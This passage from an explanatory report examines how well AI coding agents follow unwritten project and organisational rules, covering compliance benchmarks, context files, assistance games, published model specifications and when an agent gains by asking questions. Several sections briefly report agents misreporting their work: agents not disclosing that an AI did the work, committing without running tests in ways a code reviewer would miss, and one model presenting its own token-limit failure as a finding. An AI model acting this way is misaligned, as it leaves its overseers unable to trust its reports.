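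In a second set of runs, the researchers put all of a project's policies into a local file and told the agent to read it. Agents opened the file in 91.6% of runs, and compliance rose by an average of 8.75 percentage points. They still violated about 34% of the applicable policies, so failing to obtain the policy text explains only about a fifth of the original violations.

The benefit depended on the kind of policy. The table shows average compliance in OpenHands, the harness with the better results.

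| Kind of policy | Web address only | Local file supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | 63.4% | 90.1% |
| Pull requests and releases | 39.6% | 58.9% |
| Tests | 71.0% | 74.6% |
| Language and framework style | 84.2% | 85.9% |
| Documentation | 62.2% | 62.6% |
| Use of AI | 20.6% | 30.7% |

Agents broke commit rules mostly because they hadn't seen them. They followed most style rules without seeing them, probably because code style is similar across many projects. But they broke most policies on AI use even when given the rules file, often by failing to disclose that an AI had done the work.

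In successful runs, 50.3% of the violations concerned how the agent worked, such as committing without running the tests. A reviewer who saw only the finished code would have missed them.

The exact rates are uncertain. Two reviewers accepted 87.2% of the 150 checking programs they examined, and 64% of all the programs only approximate the policy they check. Dang and colleagues did not measure how many of the policies human contributors break.

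### Constraints that agents were given

SWE-CC gave agents a long list of policies, so the agents may have overlooked some. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave the agent a single constraint with each task. TheQuestions were based on requests that reviewers had made in real open-source projects, such as keeping a change compatible with existing programs. The researchers used a language model to help create 303 similar situations in 75 Python repositories. For each one, they introduced a bug and wrote separate tests for the repair and the constraint.

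In one task, a program silently accepts a type of data it can't handle, and the agent must make it report an error. The constraint is that the error message must name the unsupported type. A repair that reports only "unsupported type" fixes the bug but breaks the constraint.

The four models produced 644 working repairs when they were told about the constraint, and 221 of these (34%) broke it. He, Wang and colleagues also ran the same tasks without telling the agent about the constraint. The table gives the share of working repairs that broke the constraint in each case.

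| Model | Constraint withheld | Constraint given |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 49.3% | 35.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79.2% | 53.6% |

When the models weren't told the constraint, they still met it in about half of their working repairs, so many of these constraints overlap with ordinary good practice. Stating the constraint helped every model meet it, but total working repairs fell from 706 to 644, perhaps because the extra requirement made the task harder. Each model did each task only once per condition, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

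An agent that breaks a known constraint may have understood it but applied it too narrowly, for example by fixing the reported case and overlooking three similar ones. The three stronger models had particular trouble with constraints that required a repair to cover more than the reported case, meeting them in only 46% to 63% of their working repairs. When they had to treat a missing value differently from an empty one, they did so in 74% to 82%.

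### Design constraints from code reviews

*Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing design. Its benchmark, SWE-SHIELD, links 495 issues in six projects to 1,787 constraints that a language model extracted from code reviews. The constraints exclude simple style rules and cover matters such as how to handle errors, when to reuse existing code and how to keep interfaces consistent.

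One Django issue concerned duplicate results from a database. Developers had once accepted a simple fix, a call to distinct(), but reversed it after it failed with PostgreSQL. The issue stayed open for nearly ten years, until reviewers compared three solutions and chose a different fix. An agent running Gemini 3 Pro also proposed distinct(), and its solution passed every test.

Yu and colleagues tested seven combinations of agent and model, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2. Depending on the combination, 33% to 50% of patches (proposed code changes) satisfied every constraint that applied, and 36% to 43% violated at least one. No constraint applied to the rest. Passing the tests was almost unrelated to satisfying the constraints.

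The researchers then gave four of the models the relevant constraints and asked them to revise their patches. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved most, but 30.8% of its patches still violated constraints, down from 37.2%. The other three models still had violations in more than 30% of their patches. Every model except GPT-5 passed the tests less often after revising.

Some of these constraints may have been impossible to find beforehand. SWE-SHIELD includes points that reviewers raised about the human developer's own patch for the same issue. If nobody had mentioned such a point before, the developer also failed to follow it at first and learned of it from the reviewer. Yu and colleagues also noticed that some developer-approved patches did not fully meet the constraints. The agents' violation rates would be easier to interpret if they could be compared with a rate for human first drafts.

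The scoring also adds some uncertainty. Three language models judged each patch by majority vote, and their verdicts matched those of human experts 80.8% of the time.

### How much it helps to supply the rule

SWE-CC, SWE-Gate and SWE-SHIELD all compared agents with and without the rules in front of them.

| Benchmark | What the percentage measures | Rules not supplied | Rules supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
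| SWE-CC | Applicable policies violated | 43.1% | 34.3% |
| SWE-Gate | Working repairs that broke the constraint | 49.0% | 34.3% |
| SWE-SHIELD (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | Patches that broke at least one constraint | 37.2% | 30.8% |

The percentages measure different things, but in each benchmark most violations remained after the researchers supplied the rules. Agents given norms from RepoNorm also still broke many of them. For rules of this kind, getting agents to apply what they are told seems to be a bigger problem than telling them.

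Brief's result of 95% looks very different, probably partly because many of its planted decisions only required using a particular function or component, which is easy once the agent knows its name. The planning stage may also have helped by turning each decision into a condition to check. The number of rules could matter too, since an average SWE-CC run had about 23 applicable policies, while each Brief task had only two or three planted decisions. But SWE-Gate supplied just one constraint at a time, and agents still broke it in a third of their working repairs.

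### Pull requests in real projects

Benchmarks can't show whether maintainers mind these violations enough to reject the work. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 567 pull requests that developers created with Claude Code in 157 open-source projects between February and April 2025. They compared these with 567 that the same developers made in the same projects without Claude Code.

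| | With Claude Code | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 83.8% | 91.0% |
| Merged without revision, as a share of those merged | 54.9% | 58.5% |

Maintainers rejected the agent's pull requests mainly for project-related reasons, such as preferring another solution or finding the pull request too large, and less often for faulty code. How agents work may partly explain the size. In a sample of merged pull requests, 39.9% of those made with Claude Code served more than one purpose, compared with 12.2% of the others.

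When maintainers wanted changes before merging, the most common problem was faulty code. Of the revised pull requests made with Claude Code, 47.7% needed bug fixes, 29.0% needed changes to documentation, 27.1% needed restructuring and 23.4% needed changes to code style. Some of the restructuring and style changes were probably needed because the code violated project conventions, but such changes can have other causes. Revising these pull requests took about as much work as revising those made without the agent.

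These results are better than the benchmarks suggest, perhaps because a developer who knew the project handled the agent's work before the maintainers saw it. That developer could describe the conventions in the request, correct the code before submitting it, or discard a bad attempt, which the study would not have counted. Maintainers also merge work that breaks minor rules. The study covers only the first two months after Claude Code's release, and both the tool and the models have changed a great deal since.

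### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

None of these studies used the strongest models of late 2026, but Epoch AI did when it tried to automate its own work. In Hong's November test, six models fell short of Epoch's standard for employees, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which top Epoch's index of benchmark results.

Epoch's October round used 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting on average 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Missing context could explain part of the shortfall, because the tasks require a model to gather context for itself, but most of the failures that Epoch describes from that round appear to have other causes.

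Hong and colleagues give two examples of these failures. In one, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a finding about the models' abilities. Noticing that mistake required no knowledge of Epoch.

In the other example, Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic and received many examples of Epoch's style. It produced a cluttered chart, whereas an Epoch designer made a simple one. The model didn't learn Epoch's standard from the examples. Epoch's sense of what is too cluttered resembles the collective knowledge that Collins described, because it is a shared judgement that examples can illustrate but may not fully convey.

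Two examples can't explain the whole shortfall. Epoch could measure how much of it comes from missing context by repeating the tasks with an employee available to answer the model's questions. If scores barely rose, the main problem would be judgement.

### Conventions, architecture and politics

Most of these benchmarks measure conventions. Two-thirds of SWE-CC's policies concern documentation, language style or tests. SWE-Gate covers more of how programs behave, and about half of its tasks involve errors. But it includes only constraints that its researchers could transfer to other repositories, which excludes any that depend on one organisation's teams or plans.

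Few of the tests cover architecture, or how a system is divided into parts. SWE-SHIELD comes closest, because some of its constraints concern reuse and consistent interfaces. But its agents repair existing systems and seldom have to decide which team's module should own a piece of data.

None of the benchmarks tests how agents handle organisational politics. Brief's tasks include rules that auditors can enforce, but someone had already recorded those rules as written decisions. No task required an agent to notice that two teams distrusted each other, or that nobody had consulted a manager who could veto the design.

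Researchers could build such a test from the dispute over the online shop's two address services. They could plant signs of the dispute in old tickets and review comments, then ask a group of agents to remove the duplicated code. A second group would get the same task and code without those signs. If the first group more often proposed consulting Delivery before moving its data, the agents would have noticed the dispute and acted on it.

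## Writing the context down for agents

The fourth premise of the sceptical argument is that telling an agent about the organisation, or letting it ask, does not close the gap. Companies mostly give agents this context in writing, because an agent normally starts each session with no memory of the last. Writing works best for short rules that a program can check, and less well for judgement, quarrels and secrets. Some written material also makes agents consider fewer designs.

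### Four ways to write it down

A context file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, contains instructions for coding agents. Developers keep it in the repository, and agents load it at the start of every session, so it suits rules that apply to most tasks.

A skill is a set of instructions for one kind of job that an agent loads when needed. *Knowledge Activation* gives each skill seven parts, including a procedure, the tools to use, the company rules that apply, and scripts that check the result.

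A decision record states what a team decided, which alternatives it rejected and why. Ghimire and Damian (2026) note in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* that such records are rare in open-source projects.

In retrieval, a program searches the company's existing documents for passages close in meaning to the task and adds them to what the agent reads. *Knowledge Activation* argues that a passage can resemble a request without being useful for the job. A useful passage can also fail to resemble the request. For example, a search for "export button" might miss the auditors' policy if the policy mentions only keeping evidence.

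For the invoice export, the four might look like this:

| Form | What it might contain | What people would probably leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Context file | "Get invoices through Billing's interface. Log every export." | The reasons for both rules |
| Skill | Steps for adding an export, and a script that checks for a log entry | Which unusual exports call for a talk with Billing first |
| Decision record | Why the teams chose the interface over direct reads | Who blamed whom for the outage |
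| Retrieval | The auditors' policy and a report on the outage | The sale of Billing, and anything people only said aloud |

### What projects write

*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) examined 22,854 popular, active GitHub repositories in October 2026. Of these, 26.3% had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in their main folder, as did 59.6% of the 89 repositories with the most stars (GitHub's measure of popularity). The median project's instructions were 818 words long.

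Zarzycki used language models to split the files into 341,852 statements and classify them. In an average repository, 52.6% of the statements were rules, 29.8% were descriptions, and 17.6% were references such as commands and pointers to other documents.

| Subject | Repositories with at least one rule about it |
|---|---|
| Code conventions and quality | 74.4% |
| Building and delivering the software | 72.6% |
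| How the agent should work | 67.3% |
| Testing | 60.2% |
| Version control and collaboration | 58.0% |
| Project knowledge | 54.3% |

Under a separate scheme from earlier research, about 70% of the files covered architecture and about 20% covered project management, though the second figure could be anywhere from 13% to 44%. None of the subject areas that Zarzycki reports is about teams, authority or business plans. Facts about these may appear under project knowledge or collaboration, but a model derived the subject areas from 2,500 randomly chosen statements, so a common topic would probably have had its own area.

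In Zarzycki's study, 74.0% of directives also gave no reason, and only 10.8% of repositories cited an incident or other evidence for any of their directives. The rule "Log every export" is enough for an ordinary export. But if a manager asks for a button that previews the invoices on screen, an agent that doesn't know what the auditors want can't tell whether a preview counts as an export.

The figures for topics are less reliable than those for rules and descriptions. When Zarzycki classified 60 statements himself, he agreed with the models 82–83% of the time on whether a statement was a rule or a description, but only 43–50% of the time on its topic. The census also covers only public projects, and companies may write more about their teams in private repositories.

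### Whether context files help agents finish tasks

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four combinations of agent and model, including Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2. The agents did 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, whose repositories had no context files, and 138 new tasks from 12 lesser-known repositories whose developers had written context files. Each agent worked without a context file, with an AI-generated one and, on the new tasks, with the one the developers had written.

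| Context file | Tasks | Average change in success rate | Average change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | SWE-bench Lite | −0.5% | +20% |
| AI-generated | New tasks | −2% | +23% |
| Written by developers | New tasks | +2.4% | Up to +19% |

All three changes in success could be due to chance, but the rise in cost from generated files was clear. Many of the files gave an overview of the repository, yet agents with a file took about as many steps as agents without one to reach the code they had to change. The agents followed instructions about tools. They used a tool called uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. Agents with a file also ran more tests and read more files, which helps explain the higher cost.

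Other studies disagree about whether context files reduce the cost of running an agent. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which agents with an AGENTS.md file ran for 28.6% less time and used 16.6% fewer tokens. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) compared loading the whole file with giving the agent a hint about where to look things up. Ghimire and Damian count it among the studies that found higher costs and little or no gain in success.

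Written context may still be useful for organisational facts. Gloaguen and colleagues had an AI rewrite each of the 138 new tasks as a detailed specification, and counted a solution as successful if it passed the tests. So a rule like the auditors' would either have been in the specification already or have made no difference to the score. The Brief benchmark scored agents on such unstated decisions, and supplying those decisions raised scores by a large margin, although the benchmark's design favoured the product.

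### Whether agents follow them

Voria and colleagues checked whether agents' real commits followed the instructions in context files, matching 621 versions of these files with 6,541 commits in 268 repositories. A language model picked out explicit instructions that an agent could act on and that would leave evidence in the changed files. "Run the linter" fails the last condition, because the files don't show whether the agent ran it.

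Another model then wrote ten candidate scripts for checking each instruction. The researchers kept the best one if it gave the right answer on at least two sample cases and another script largely agreed with it. They could check 2,053 instructions against at least one commit.

On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the commits it applied to. They always followed 54.4% of the instructions, never followed 37.3%, and followed the rest some of the time. For instructions about architecture, the average was 38.2%, but there were only 40 of them, and the difference from other categories was not statistically significant.

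Half of the instructions had three or fewer relevant commits, which makes "always" and "never" more likely by chance, but 86.2% of instructions with at least five were still either always or never followed. Faulty scripts are a more serious concern, since only 67 of the 94 that a researcher inspected worked correctly. The most common fault was to treat an example in the context file as the rule itself, which could fail commits that followed the real rule. Some of the "never" results are therefore probably measurement errors. Other scripts reported compliance when they had found nothing to check, which raises the average, so it is hard to say whether 59.8% is too high or too low.

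### Whether the files match the code

An agent may also ignore an instruction because the surrounding code does the opposite. Ghimire and Damian compared 3,602 context files from 3,346 projects with the projects' code. They checked 41,090 path claims (where a file or folder is) and 184 dependency rules (what one part of the program may import from another).

Ghimire and Damian estimate that only 2.2% of the path claims were wrong, compared with 3.5% of those in the projects' README files, which are written for people. When a file or folder moved or disappeared, developers or their agents corrected 61% of the outdated claims, mostly in the same commit. The rest usually stayed wrong, although the study followed most claims for only a couple of months.

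The dependency rules were less accurate. Existing code broke at least 33 of the 184 rules (18%) on the day developers wrote them. In 26 of these cases, all the offending code was older than the project's first context file. One file banned a library from business code that already imported it 107 times. In the examples Ghimire and Damian looked at, the teams seemed to be describing the architecture they wanted, often because they were moving away from an old library.

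Such rules are one of the few places where a team writes down its plans, but most of the files don't mark them as goals. An agent then finds code that contradicts its instructions. Ghimire and Damian suggest stating the target, the current exceptions and the direction of change. For example, Reporting could write: "New exports must use Billing's interface. The annual report still reads the tables directly, and we are replacing it." An agent that found the annual report's code would then know not to copy it.

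### When more material makes design worse

Even accurate material can narrow the range of designs an agent considers. In *When Context Hurts*, Vigraham (2026) gave ten design tasks to teams of five agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4. One team worked on a task first, and later teams received one kind of material from its work:

- the full transcript of its discussion
- a list of the trade-offs it had considered
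- a polished design document
- the alternatives it had rejected
- its finished code

Another group received an unrelated technical document, and one more received nothing. Each combination ran 20 times. Vigraham listed 5 to 10 known trade-offs for each task, and a language model judged what share of them each team had discussed.

The same material could have opposite effects on different tasks. The table shows the percentage-point change for two tasks. A rate limiter caps how many requests a user can send, and a Kubernetes operator manages other programs on a group of computers.

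| Material | Rate limiter (3.3% with nothing added) | Kubernetes operator (47.5% with nothing added) |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | +55.8 | −21.9 |
| List of trade-offs | +17.5 | −11.9 |
| Design document | +15.8 | −15.0 |
| Rejected alternatives | +66.7 | −4.4 |
| Code | +33.3 | −15.0 |
| Unrelated document | +35.8 | −0.6 |

Without added text, nearly all the rate-limiter teams built the standard solution without discussing others, and any added text made this less common. The Kubernetes teams discussed about half of the trade-offs without added text, and Vigraham suggests that the earlier team's work kept them to that team's view of the problem. Transcripts significantly reduced the discussion of trade-offs on five of the ten tasks. Rejected alternatives never did significant harm, perhaps because they rule out an option without proposing one.

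Vigraham concludes that added material can help or harm depending on how widely a team explores without it, and reports a correlation of −0.82 between that breadth and the material's effect. He recommends one trial run without added material before deciding whether to supply any. But the correlation depends heavily on the rate limiter task. For transcripts, it is −0.83 across all ten tasks and only about −0.3 without that one. The evidence that added material harms particular tasks is stronger than the evidence for the rule that predicts when it will.

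Discussing more trade-offs also doesn't necessarily lead to a better design. Companies often write decision records so that nobody reopens a settled question. If Reporting and Billing have agreed on the interface, an agent that reads the record and doesn't reconsider direct reads is doing what they want. Narrowing the discussion is harmful when the question is still open, or when the reasons for the old decision no longer apply.

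### How OpenAI moved team knowledge into the repository

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI that built an internal product without writing any code by hand. Three engineers, later seven, directed the company's Codex agents. In five months, the agents produced about a million lines of code and about 1,500 merged pull requests.

The team first tried one large AGENTS.md. It crowded out the task and the code, the agents couldn't tell which rules mattered most or which were still true, and people stopped maintaining it. The team replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that works as a table of contents for a folder of design documents, product specifications and plans. The plans for complex work include a log of decisions. Automated checks look for outdated or badly linked documents, and an agent regularly searches for descriptions that no longer match the code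 and proposes corrections.

Lopopolo writes that whatever an agent can't access while it runs "effectively doesn't exist", including chat threads and knowledge in people's heads. If the team agreed on a design pattern in chat, they also had to record it in the repository. When documenting a rule didn't change the agents' behaviour enough, the team wrote a program to check the code against it. An agent that breaks the rule immediately gets an error message explaining how to fix the problem.

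The invoice export could work the same way. A check that fails when an export writes no log would give the agent an error message for a mistake that would otherwise pass every test.

The account is encouraging, but it has no comparison group and comes from the company that sells Codex. The team was also small and began with an empty repository, so it had few internal boundaries to explain and no code shaped by past disagreements. Lopopolo says the team doesn't yet know how coherent the architecture will remain over several years.

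### Whether people can write down everything they know

In *Mise en Place for Agentic Coding*, Zigler (2026) comes close to saying that people can write down unstated organisational context for agents. He refers to Polanyi's remark that people know more than they can tell, and calls the skill of writing for agents "the discipline of telling it anyway".

His evidence comes from a five-hour programming competition. He spent about two hours preparing ten documents, 9,386 words in all, which included his dictated thoughts on teaching. Four agents then built a classroom research tool from 64 written tasks, and the architecture needed no restructuring before the tool went live. Zigler acknowledges that this is one case without a control group, and that his own experience as a teacher and engineer probably helped. He was also the only person the tool had to satisfy while he built it, with no other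 team to object.

The claim is most plausible for what Collins calls relational knowledge, which people could state but haven't. It fails if nobody has decided the matter yet, as may be true of Billing's sale.

Judgement is hard to write down. Naur would doubt that the engineer who is good at dealing with Billing could turn her skill into rules. The company could instead record her answers about particular designs, and after a hundred answers an agent might predict the next one fairly well. This would work as long as new requests resembled old ones and the two teams' expectations stayed the same. However, examples don't always convey a standard, as Epoch AI found with its graphics.

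OpenAI's team has tried harder than most to write everything down, but its engineers are still turning their review comments into new documents and checks. Lopopolo says they are also still learning how to encode human judgement. *Harness Engineering*, a response on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, argues that such efforts "can only go so far" and should direct people's input to where it matters most.

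### What is worth writing

Somebody has to spend time writing the context file and keeping it up to date. Updating is harder for organisational facts than for facts about code, because a program can detect that a folder named in the file no longer exists, but not that Billing has a new manager who doesn't care about the old quarrel. A statement about people therefore needs a date and the name of someone who will review it.

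Some facts are too sensitive to record, and people withhold others on purpose. A company can sometimes write down a rule that follows from a secret without revealing the secret. "Add no new direct reads of Billing's database" would protect the sale without mentioning it. But an agent that doesn't know the reason for the rule can't judge when an exception would be harmless, and an employee might guess why the rule appeared.

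Writing down the reasons also helps developers, who don't have to interrupt a colleague to ask for them. At Yahoo, which uses 87 skills of the kind that *Knowledge Activation* proposes, 67 engineers who answered a survey reported saving an average of 2.6 hours a week each. These are the engineers' own estimates, and the paper's author works at Yahoo. But even if the true saving were a quarter of that, the 67 would together save about 44 hours a week, which would make up for a lot of time spent writing.

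The auditors' rule is a good one to write down first because it takes one sentence, rarely changes, embarrasses nobody and is easy to check automatically. An account of the quarrel has none of these advantages. The teams could instead record what they agreed afterwards, such as how much notice Billing gives before changing a table, without saying who was to blame.

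## Acting for an organisation the agent cannot observe

Some requests will raise questions that no rule covers, however carefully Reporting and Billing write down their rules. The agent then has to ask someone, guess, or choose a design that does little damage if it turns out to be wrong. Asking is often the best choice because one answer can save days of work. But the agent first has to notice that it has a question, then find someone who knows the answer and has the authority to decide.

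### Why instructions leave gaps

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a principal's instructions to an AI system with a contract between people. A complete contract would cover every possible situation, but economists and legal scholars have long accepted that people usually can't write one. Even a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten.

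Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield write mainly about reward functions, which score an AI system's actions, but the reasons they give for gaps in contracts also apply to a written request.

| Why contracts have gaps | How this could affect the request for an invoice export |
|---|---|
| People can't think of everything | The manager has forgotten about the auditors |
| Working out every term takes too much effort | Listing every policy on exports would take longer than building the button |
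| Nobody could check whether a term was met | No test can show whether the design will annoy Billing |
| The parties expect to revise the terms | The manager plans to try a first version and then ask for changes |
| The parties expect someone else to fill the gaps | The manager assumes that a code reviewer will catch anything serious |
| One party is protecting private information | The manager knows about the sale but can't mention it |

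People manage with incomplete contracts because laws and customs supply the missing terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worwhose contract pays her for each box she carries across a room. If a vase stands in her path, she walks around it. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she knows people would blame her for breaking it. Lawyers call an obligation like this an implied term. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would ignore the vase.

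A general rule such as "change as little as possible" can't replace her judgement. If injured patients urgently need the equipment in the boxes, most people would accept a broken vase, unless perhaps the patients considered it sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore think that AI systems must learn to predict what a community would condemn. They doubt that anyone could build a full list of the community's values into such systems.

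The need for the auditors' log depends on one company's rules, so an agent that had learned such values could still miss it. A contractor in her first week might miss it too, although she would have more chances to hear about it from colleagues.

The same paper also draws a lesson about measurement from economics. If a school pays teachers according to pupils' test scores, the teachers may neglect skills the tests don't cover. Similarly, a company that judged coding agents only by whether their code passed tests might get worse designs.

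### Assistance games

One response to incomplete instructions is to build a system that knows it is uncertain about what its principal wants. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define this as a game between a human and a robot, now often called an assistance game. It has these parts:

- a set of states of the world, which both players can see
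- a set of actions for each player
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state, depending on the current state and both actions
- a reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where s is the state, aᴴ and aᴿ are the two actions, and θ represents what the human wants
- a probability distribution over starting states and values of θ, which both players know
- a discount factor, which gives less weight to later rewards.

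Only the human knows θ, but both players receive the same reward. The robot therefore benefits from learning what the human wants, and the human benefits from teaching it.

In one of the paper's examples, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.51, so she slightly prefers paperclips. If she makes two paperclips, the robot may conclude that she strongly prefers them and make 90, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot can infer that she values them about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 on her own items but gains her 4.1 on the robot's.

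This works only if the robot understands that she is teaching. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that what a robot should learn from a human's action depends on her whole strategy, including what she would have done if she had wanted something else.

Such a game describes a sensible way for coding agents to treat a request, though they don't work through one before they write code. The request is evidence of what the principal wants, and an agent could improve that evidence by asking a question.

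### When the principal is an organisation

The standard assistance game has one human, who knows what she wants. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues suggested extending it to groups of people with competing aims but did not do so themselves.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that serves several people and tries to maximise the sum of their payoffs. Those people may have a reason to mislead it. Suppose reading Billing's tables directly would save Reporting four days of work but give Billing six days of extra work. That is a net loss of two days, so the agent should use the interface. If Reporting says it would save eight days, the agent calculates a net gain of two and reads the tables directly. Billing could exaggerate too, and then neither team's figures would be much use.

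Gibbard's theorem, a result about collective decisions, shows how hard this is to prevent. It implies that when a fixed procedure chooses among at least three possible outcomes and no single person dictates the result, people can't always work out their best move from their true preferences alone, because it may depend on what others do.

People have less reason to mislead the agent when doing so leaves them worse off. In the game that Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues analyse, people first choose among options themselves, and the agent learns from their choices. Anyone who pretends to prefer a poor option gets its poor payoff. In a later paper, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) show that people's work reveals their preferences if their own actions earn a large enough share of the total reward. If agents do most of a company's programming, however, developers have less to lose by giving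 a false impression, so this safeguard may weaken.

Companies usually settle conflicts by giving someone the authority to decide, so the agent has to know whose decision it is. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a distinction from economics between formal authority, the right to make a choice, and real authority, the ability to carry it out. Reporting's manager has the right to add a button to her dashboard, but she may have no right to make Billing support a new use of its tables. An agent with a password for Billing's database can read the tables even if nobody has given Reporting permission.

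The game also assumes that θ exists before play begins, which is false if the directors haven't decided whether to sell Billing.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Companies that develop AI models publish documents about whose instructions a model should follow and how it should handle gaps in them. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which the company uses in training, describes the values and behaviour it wants from its Claude models. Anthropic's summary of the document lists three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and the users of those products.

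Anthropic writes about Claude in terms such as "virtue" and "wisdom" because it expects the model's reasoning to draw on human concepts. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) contrasts this emphasis on character with OpenAI's greater reliance on rules of action. Good character might help an agent respect unstated norms, but the agent can't use it to discover a rule known only to the finance department.

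OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. The previous version (OpenAI, 2025) gave tool results no authority unless a higher-level instruction granted it. Mowshowitz finds the ranking of authority basically unchanged in the current version.

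A company that builds its own coding tool could use this ranking to protect Billing. If it included "Add no new direct reads of Billing's database" in the developer's instructions, that rule would outrank a request from Reporting's manager. The same sentence in an old ticket would reach the agent as a tool result, so it would count as evidence of what Billing wants but not as an instruction. The ranking doesn't help when two managers disagree, because both are users.

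OpenAI also limits how far a model may act on wishes it has inferred. The new Spec, as Mowshowitz quotes it, says that a purely literal model fails in cases nobody anticipated, but that a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants replaces that person's judgement with its own. The model should point out overlooked consequences and leave the decision to the person. OpenAI had earlier described benefiting humanity as OpenAI's goal, which models should not pursue autonomously. By the same reasoning, an agent shouldn't override Reporting's manager based on its own view of what is good for the company.

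KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) explains the new section on context in OpenAI's Model Spec. An inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. The model should ask or state its assumption when a matter is unclear or sensitive, or when an action would be expensive. In one of the Spec's examples, an agent pays invoices automatically but asks before paying one whose bank details have changed.

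Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. Unlike changed bank details, which are a clear warning, the request for an invoice export contains no warning. He also notes that users can now override the principle of controlling side effects, so Reporting's manager could waive it even when the side effects affect Billing. The change may make little practical difference, because users already had much of this power.

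Neither document shows how models behave in practice. Anthropic warns that Claude might not always live up to its constitution, and OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026).

### What an answer is worth

An agent could decide whether to ask by comparing the effort of asking with the work the answer is likely to save. In the gift voucher example, storing a currency with each voucher takes five days now, or 20 days if the shop adds it later. Suppose the agent estimates a 30% chance that the shop will need it.

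- Building it now costs 5 days.
- Leaving it out costs 0.3 × 20 = 6 days on average.
- With a perfectly reliable answer, the agent builds it only if the shop will need it, which costs 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 days on average.

Without an answer, the best choice takes 5 days, so an answer can save up to 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 days. The agent should ask if asking takes less time than that.

For any probability p, the value of a perfect answer in days is

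min(5, 20p) − 5p

where min(5, 20p) is the cost of the best choice without an answer.

| Chance that the shop will need currencies | Best choice without an answer | Value of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Leave it out | 0.75 days |
| 25% | Either | 3.75 days |
| 30% | Build it now | 3.5 days |
| 60% | Build it now | 2 days |
| 95% | Build it now | 0.25 days |

The answer is worth most at 25%, where the two choices look equally good to the agent. It is worth little when the agent is already nearly certain, provided that certainty is justified.

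An answer also can't save more work than the safe choice requires. If writing a log takes the agent 20 minutes, learning that nobody needs one saves at most 20 minutes. The agent should write the log without asking whether it is needed, although it may still have to ask what the log should contain.

### Unreliable answers and interruptions

Suppose a manager's answer about next year's plans is right 80% of the time, whether or not the shop will need currencies. The shop needs them in 30 of 100 such cases. She says yes in 24 of those 30 and in 14 of the other 70. The agent builds early in all 38 cases, which takes 190 days. She says no in the remaining 62 and is wrong in six, which adds 120 days. The average is 3.1 days per case, so her answer saves 1.9 days per case.

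| Chance that the answer is right | Average cost after asking | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.5 days | 3.5 days |
| 90% | 2.3 days | 2.7 days |
| 80% | 3.1 days | 1.9 days |
| 60% | 4.7 days | 0.3 days |
| 50% | 5 days | 0 days |

Even the answer that is right 60% of the time is worth more than two hours, so it would justify a half-hour conversation but not stopping work for two days. Waiting for a reply often loses more time than the conversation itself, and the agent can reduce that loss by working on other parts of the task in the meantime.

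Most design decisions are much smaller than this one. If the work would take 24 minutes now or 96 minutes later, and the chance of needing it is still 30%, a perfect answer would save about 17 minutes on average. Interrupting the manager for half an hour to get that answer would waste time, and 20 such questions would take up more than a working day.

Too many questions can also make the answers worse. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI warned that frequent confirmations can train users to approve everything automatically. It therefore wanted the model and the user to agree at the start on what the model may do, which side effects are acceptable, and when it must pause. That discussion should cover the most important uncertainties and skip trivial ones.

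### Questions the agent doesn't think to ask

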